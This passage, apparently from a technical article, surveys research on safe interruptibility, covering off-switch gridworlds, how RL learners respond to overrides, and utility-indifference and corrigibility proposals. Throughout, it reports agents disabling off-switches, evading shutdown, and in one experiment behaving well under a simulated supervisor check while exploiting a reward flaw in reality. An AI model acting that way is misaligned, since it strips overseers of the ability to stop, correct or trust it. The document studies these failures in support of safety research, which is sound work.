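The second detail is the length of the return, which Leike and colleagues set to one step to avoid partly on-policy behaviour. Rainbow normally adds up several real rewards before it bootstraps, and some of those rewards may come from steps the agent did not choose.

The interruption in the gridworld is also an override, not a termination, because the agent stays on the tile and keeps losing 1 per step. Suppose the interruption instead ended the episode five steps into the ten-step path and was recorded in the data as a termination. The direct path would then return 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 40 = 17.5 on average, compared with 36 for the path that presses the button, so Rainbow would have had a good reason to press it.

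Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran the same test on four language models without training them on it. The models saw the grid as text and received no explanation of the goal or the tiles. The limit was 50 steps:

| Model | Performance score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.9 | −46.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.4 | −8.9 |
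| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.3 | −1.6 |

An episode that never reaches the goal scores −50, so GPT-4.1-mini evidently failed to find the goal in most episodes, and its score is little evidence of how it responds to interruptions. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-235B-Thinking misidentified the interruption tile, marked "I", as an item to collect, and when the interruption came, it concluded that it must have picked the item up. It looks almost perfectly safe, but it might behave quite differently if it identified the tile correctly.

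A newer gridworld, in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), can distinguish two forms of resistance to shutdown. The agent can press a button that disables a shutdown tile in advance, or it can step on a particular tile and reject the shutdown there.

### Which learners adapt to changed actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the distinction between off-policy and on-policy learners does not separate those that ignore interruptions from those that avoid them, although the contrast between Rainbow and A2C suggests that it does. The paper covers any rule that can replace the action an agent chooses, whether the cause is a supervisor, a safety constraint or a damaged motor.

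They compared four algorithms on two of Leike and colleagues' tests. One was a slightly modified off-switch gridworld. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal, which gives a small reward but makes most of its later actions random. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe-Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa like ordinary Sarsa. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and moves towards those that earn the most reward.

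| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa leaves the off-switch alone even though it is on-policy. An algorithm's behaviour here depends on whether the changed actions affect the quantity it optimises. They affect Empirical Sarsa's target and the total reward that guides the evolution strategy, but not the targets of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa. The result for Virtual Sarsa is a little less clear than it looks in the table, because individual runs switched between strategies during training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to their fixed learning rate.

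None of the four algorithms passes both tests. A learner that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off-switch alone but also fails to protect itself from damage. The designer can get the desired behaviour in both cases by recording the two events differently. If the data contain the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the random movements as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. The same mechanism makes a mislabelled interruption harmful.

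A third experiment shows what an agent may do if it adapts fully to its supervisor. The agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one, but 10% of the time it gets the other task instead. In either task, it can do the work properly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns 2 in reality and 0 in simulation, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

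Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa choose the real task and try to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor keeps stopping them and their average reward is −2.6. Empirical Sarsa chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there, averaging 0.6. The evolution strategy learns to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, averaging 2.7. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

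Some designers do want an agent to learn from interventions, but training it only to avoid them can also go wrong. Pronovost and colleagues tested such a method on their simulated spacecraft, with an expert who intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. The agent learned to prevent interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

### Handing control back

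An agent that ignores interruptions when it learns may still behave badly after one. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) extend Langlois and Everitt's framework to agents that observe only part of their surroundings. They simulate a drone that must fly through moving air traffic to its destination with incomplete sensor data. Its policy uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of past observations.

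During an override, the network keeps updating this summary, but from observations produced by someone else's manoeuvres. Conrad and colleagues found that the summary then contained less usable information about the task, and that the drone was more likely to collide after it regained control. The altered summary led to different actions, which took the drone along a different path and altered the summary further.

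Three tested designs give the network information about the interruption. The best reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard recurrent policy, without making uninterrupted flights worse. Safe interruptibility does not cover this problem, because these interruptions came after the drone had finished training.

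## Whether planners with a learned model can be safely interruptible

Q-learning is safely interruptible because its target uses the value of the best available next action, even if a person is about to make the agent do something else. A planner that searches a learned model similarly compares its own actions at each predicted state and keeps the best. But the planner also relies on the model to predict what each action leads to, and the model may have learned that some actions lead to a stop. The planner can then look for actions that avoid the stop.

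### Two ways to log the same stop

In the earlier gateway example, a person has a 90% chance at each step of making the robot stand still. Running on behind the gate is worth 10, and γ = 0.9. Suppose the robot spends 100 steps in the gateway and chooses to run every time, but the person overrides 90 of these choices.

The program can store the action the robot intended:

| Stored action | Next state | Reward | Number of steps |
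|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Gateway | 0 | 90 |
| Run | Behind the gate | 1 | 10 |

From these data, the model learns that running fails nine times out of ten, as if the floor were slippery. The planner values the gateway at 5.3 and the direct route at 1 + 0.9 × 5.3 = 5.7, so it takes the detour, which is worth 9. If the data also included steps after the robot had disabled the remote control, the model would predict that running always works once the control is disabled. The direct route would be worth 10 again, and the planner would give up as much as 1 point of reward to disable the control.

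The program can instead store the action the motors executed:

| Stored action | Next state | Reward | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Gateway | 0 | 90 |
| Run | Behind the gate | 1 | 10 |

Now the model learns that standing still keeps the robot where it is and that running always works. Both are true, but the model doesn't predict that a person will make the robot stand still. The planner scores the direct route at 10 and takes it, although the robot earns only 5.7 on average.

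The second method can also work for a stop that ends the run, if the program logs "halt" as a separate action followed by the end of the episode, so that the model can link the end to halting. DreamerV3's latent state includes the latest action, so its continuation predictor could learn that episodes end after "halt" and continue after "run". The planner would then have a reason not to choose "halt" itself, but no reason to avoid the gateway.

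Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can count an intervention as part of the environment only if it depends on what the policy does in the current state, and not on the rest of the policy. If a supervisor first tests the whole policy in simulation, as in their experiment with a real and a simulated task, no table of transitions like the first one can represent the intervention.

### How a stop can still enter the model

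Storing the executed action helps only if the model uses it. In the gateway data, a model that ignores the action and always predicts "still in the gateway" is right 90% of the time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an extreme case in which the model is a lookup table that returns the recorded next state for every recorded state. The table fits the data perfectly but is useless for comparing actions. Holtman expects random exploration and a preference for simple models to prevent this in most cases.

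The log also records how often the robot stands still in the gateway. A second model, trained to predict the agent's own actions, would learn that the robot usually stands still there. Holtman discusses this kind of self-knowledge but leaves it out of the models his agents plan with. A policy trained to imitate the log would learn to reproduce the overrides, but MuZero's learned policy probably would not, because it is trained to match the search rather than the executed actions.

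Interruptions can also affect a planner through the value estimate at the end of a rollout. DreamerV3's critic trains partly on stored episodes, so rewards lost during forced standstills can lower the value it assigns to the gateway, even if the transition model does not represent the standstills at all.

Deleting the interrupted episodes creates a different error. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example with two actions whose true values are γ/3 and γ/2. The first action sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts. Deleting those episodes leaves only the more successful attempts, which doubles the first action's estimated value to 2γ/3, so the agent prefers the action that sometimes gets it interrupted.

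### A planner that considers every computable environment

Orseau and Armstrong prove that one model-based planner can be safely interruptible, although no computer could run it. The agent searches a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments for the first that agrees with everything it has observed, then follows the best policy for that environment. It occasionally explores by acting at random, for periods that grow with the logarithm of time. Orseau and Armstrong use this agent instead of AIXI because AIXI is optimal only relative to its initial beliefs and may explore too little to correct them.

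The theorem covers only the weaker form of safe interruptibility, which concerns the average gap over time. Roughly, the proof is that if the agent settles on a wrong model whose best policy is clearly worse than the truly best policy, following one of these two policies for long enough must produce an observation that contradicts the model. Random exploration will eventually follow that policy for long enough by chance, without an interruption, and the agent will discard the model.

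Interruptions do not mislead the agent about its environment because they change only its actions, and its history contains the actions it actually took. This corresponds to the second table.

Like Q-learning, the agent must ignore some button presses to explore. The original version explored so rarely that it would still have to ignore 38% of presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong made it explore more often, which reduces that share to 7%.

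Even so, the guarantee may take an extremely long time to take effect. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that is 1 point better, the contradiction in the proof can take up to 29 steps to appear. Exploration phases reach that length only after about 4 trillion steps. With four possible actions, a random phase then has about a 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ chance of following a particular sequence of 29 actions. The theorem also does not cover random environments, such as one with a gate that shuts half the time.

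Exploration can make an agent unsafe to rely on interrupting, even if the agent has no incentive to avoid being stopped. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that asymptotically optimal agents have to keep trying everything. Every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. By the same reasoning, the agent would eventually destroy its off-switch unless doing so had become impossible.

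Yudkowsky objects more generally, in *Interruptibility*, that safe interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it does not help if an agent foresees an interruption before anyone has stopped it. This objection does not apply to the universal agent as Orseau and Armstrong define it, because the agent's models predict what follows from executed actions. The override happens before the action is executed, so no model predicts the override.

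But a real override is physical hardware. A robot that had seen a button stop other robots could learn that its own command to run may not reach its wheels. The "action" in its model would then be the command rather than the movement, as in the first table. Yudkowsky's objection applies to such a robot even if its program correctly logs every executed action.

### Planning in an edited model

Holtman proposes removing the stop's effect from the model before the agent plans. He distinguishes between the learning world, where the agent acts and collects data, and the planning world, the model in which it compares plans. A designer can deliberately make the planning world inaccurate.

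In his off-switch design, the agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". Pressing the button in the learning world sets the mode to "stop", and from then on the agent performs only a null action. The planning world has no such modes, so the model can still predict that someone will press the button, but the press does not affect what the agent can do next there.

Suppose that every end in the original gate example, where the gate ends half of all episodes on the direct route, is a person pressing stop. Editing the model raises c from 0.5 to 1, so the direct route scores 10 and the detour 9. Recording the presses as truncations would give the same scores, but a designer who edits the model can keep the original version for forecasts.

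The design includes two other automatic stops that are missing from the planning world. One halts the agent after a fixed number of steps. The other halts it when its expected return rises above a limit, which Holtman treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful.

The agent uses the reward function only in the planning world, where these stops do not reduce its reward. Holtman argues that anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent agent to notice lost reward and remove the stops is confusing the two worlds.

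Planning as if the stop button did not exist requires a model in which the designer can find the stop and remove it. Holtman's diagrams represent the stop as a separate variable, but DreamerV3 has no part of its latent state reserved for it. If the model has learned to predict that the robot stays motionless after the button is pressed, setting the continuation flag c to 1 does not make the imagined robot move again.

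Removing the direct effect of a stop from the planning world can also leave the agent with indirect reasons to prevent one. Holtman gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for making paperclips and considers threatening people to make them help. The stop button does not work in the planning world, but it still affects how the people there behave. If the agent's model predicts that threats work better once nobody can reach the button, the agent has a reason to block access to it before making threats.

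People in an edited model may also react to the edit. In simulations of a related design, people could change the agent's reward function through an input terminal, but the terminal had no effect in the world model the agent planned with. The people in that model physically attacked the agent because they had no working terminal. A planner might likewise prepare for an attack that real people, who have a working button, would have no reason to make.

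### Compensating the agent for being stopped

A planner can also be indifferent to a stop that it predicts correctly. The score of one step is r + γ[cV′ + (1 − c)T]. If the terminal value T equals the value of continuing V′, this reduces to r + γV′, whatever the value of c. In the gate example:

Direct route: 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10) = 10

Detour: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

The planner takes the direct route, although it still predicts a 50% chance of being stopped.

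*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced this idea with the example of an AI system that people can destroy with explosives. Normally, the system would have a reason to take control of the detonator. Armstrong's method adjusts the value of the outcomes in which the explosives go off so that, on average, they are worth as much to the system as the outcomes in which they don't. The designers do not need to understand the system's other goals.

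A single constant is not enough, because the value of continuing changes, as it does for the delivery robot on its way to a delivery. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that an agent might start out indifferent and then win the lottery, which would give it a reason to prevent its shutdown. They therefore add a correction f to whatever the agent earns after a shutdown:

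f = expected value if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown value if someone does

If continuing is worth 10 and the robot earns 2 for shutting down tidily, f is 8 and both outcomes are worth 10.

The correction has to use the planner's own value estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of its environment, but add that an agent with a different model should compute the correction from its own model. Suppose the planner values continuing at 10, while a separate, more accurate network estimates 9, and the designer uses 9 for T. At the gate, the robot would then give up as much as 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45 of reward to avoid being stopped.

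The choice of events that the correction averages over also matters. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after tails, so the agent builds the arm.

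Comparing outcomes from the same moment removes this incentive. After tails, continuing is worth 0, so the compensation should also make the stop worth 0. But the arm always presses the button after tails, so the agent never observes what happens after tails without a press. In Armstrong's mathematical version of this problem, the average value of an outcome that is certain not to happen is zero divided by zero. A planner with a learned model could still estimate the value, but only by extrapolating from other situations.

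Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, the compensated agent behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will press it. It will therefore take some very bad bets. Suppose the agent gains 1 point from a bet if nobody presses the button and loses 100 points if somebody does. The compensation cancels the loss, so the agent takes the bet even if somebody will almost certainly press the button.

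### Indifference does not protect the off-switch

An agent that loses nothing by being stopped may still damage the mechanism that stops it. Suppose the cable of the delivery robot's stop button lies across the floor, and driving over the cable saves 0.01 points but may break it. With T = V′, a working button adds nothing to the planner's predicted return, so the robot drives over the cable.

Holtman describes a similar problem with his input terminal. The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it can still use the terminal's metal to make paperclips. He suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal close to the factory, so that the agent always has an easier source. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the designers anticipating every use the agent might find for the parts.

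Soares and colleagues prove that their compensated agent will not pay any cost, however small, to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and the machines can either obey a stop command or ignore it:

| | Machines obey | Machines ignore the command |
|---|---|---|
| Value if nobody presses stop | 10 | 10.01 |
| Shutdown value before compensation | 2 | −100 |
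| Compensation | 8 | 110.01 |
| Total value if someone presses stop | 10 | 10.01 |

The designers assign −100 to a shutdown that leaves machines running, but the compensation rises to cancel that loss, so the agent still gains 0.01 by writing software that ignores the command. Holtman's agent has the same weakness. If it builds a second agent to help with its task, it has no reason in the planning world to include an off-switch, and stopping the first agent would not stop the second.

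Soares and colleagues ask for more than indifference. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' corrections, which includes repairing a broken shutdown button or at least reporting that it is broken. *The shutdown problem* likewise aims for a useful agent that leaves the button working and under human control.

The Arbital encyclopedia article *Utility indifference* explains why safe interruptibility is harder to achieve for agents that can change their own code. An agent could remove its shutdown function without losing anything, because the compensation would offset the damage. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would also lose nothing by deleting the correction itself. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full shutdown value, so that the agent has a small reason to keep the correction.

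This could also help with the machines. If the correction leaves 1% of the shutdown value in place, a stop is worth 10.02 with obedient machines and 9.01 with disobedient ones. If a stop is reasonably likely, the agent has a reason to make the machines obey. But it also gains 0.02 from being stopped, so the off-switch gets some protection at the expense of some of the agent's indifference to being stopped.

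Another option is to penalise damage directly. Holtman proposes placing sensors around the agent's computer and capping the reward, so that the agent can gain at most B by tampering. If the penalty for a detected intrusion is 200B, even a plan with a 99% chance of going unnoticed has an expected penalty of 2B, which exceeds the maximum gain. However, a very large penalty could lead the agent to build expensive or dangerous defences around the protected area. Soares and colleagues are sceptical of penalties in general, because penalties give an agent a reason to search for forms of interference that the designer's definition does not cover.

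### Telling a stop from a real danger

These methods are useful only if designers apply them to the right episode ends. If a designer removes every predicted end from the planning score, the planner ignores falls and collisions as well as stop buttons.

Suppose the delivery robot's battery fails in 1% of steps everywhere. In the kitchen, the cook also stops the robot in 9% of steps, and on the stairs it falls in 9% of steps. The table shows how much the predicted ends lower the score of a step when continuing is worth 10, γ = 0.9 and any end that counts has a terminal value of zero:

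| Place | All ends count | No ends count | Only faults and falls count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Kitchen | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Stairs | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

If the planner counts all predicted ends, the robot avoids the cook as much as the stairs. If it counts none, the robot will use the stairs to save even 0.01 points. The last column gives the intended behaviour, but the planner must predict stops separately from other ends. Langlois and Everitt found the same conflict in model-free learners, as the ones that left the off-switch alone also drank the whisky.

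The end flag alone cannot distinguish stops from other ends, and the images may not either. Suppose that in one building the cook presses a hidden remote control, while in another the oven's heat trips a fuse equally often. If both buildings produce the same images and flags, no learning algorithm can tell from these data which ends are stops.

Often the missing label is easy to record. A robot's controller has to receive a stop signal to obey it, so it can store the signal with the end flag. This doesn't work if someone pulls out the battery or cuts the power to the building. A classifier could guess the cause of those ends from the last images, but its mistakes would restore part of the original incentive. If it labels 10% of the cook's stops as faults, the predicted risk of a fault in the kitchen rises by 0.9 percentage points, and the robot will give up as much as 0.08 points per step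 to avoid the cook.

Even with correct labels, a planner that ignores stops may miss the dangers they prevented. For example, a drone's planner may not predict crashes if a supervisor always stopped the drone before it hit a wall. The designer can reduce this risk by also recording why people intervened, or by penalising the behaviour that led them to intervene.

Even a harmless stop can be worth preparing for. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its work so that the interruption does little damage. A planner that ignores the stop might start carrying a pan of hot soup at 1:59. Compensating the agent for the interruption does not solve this, because the compensation also covers what it loses by being unprepared, so it has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong leave the problem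 open and suggest it may need a completely different solution.
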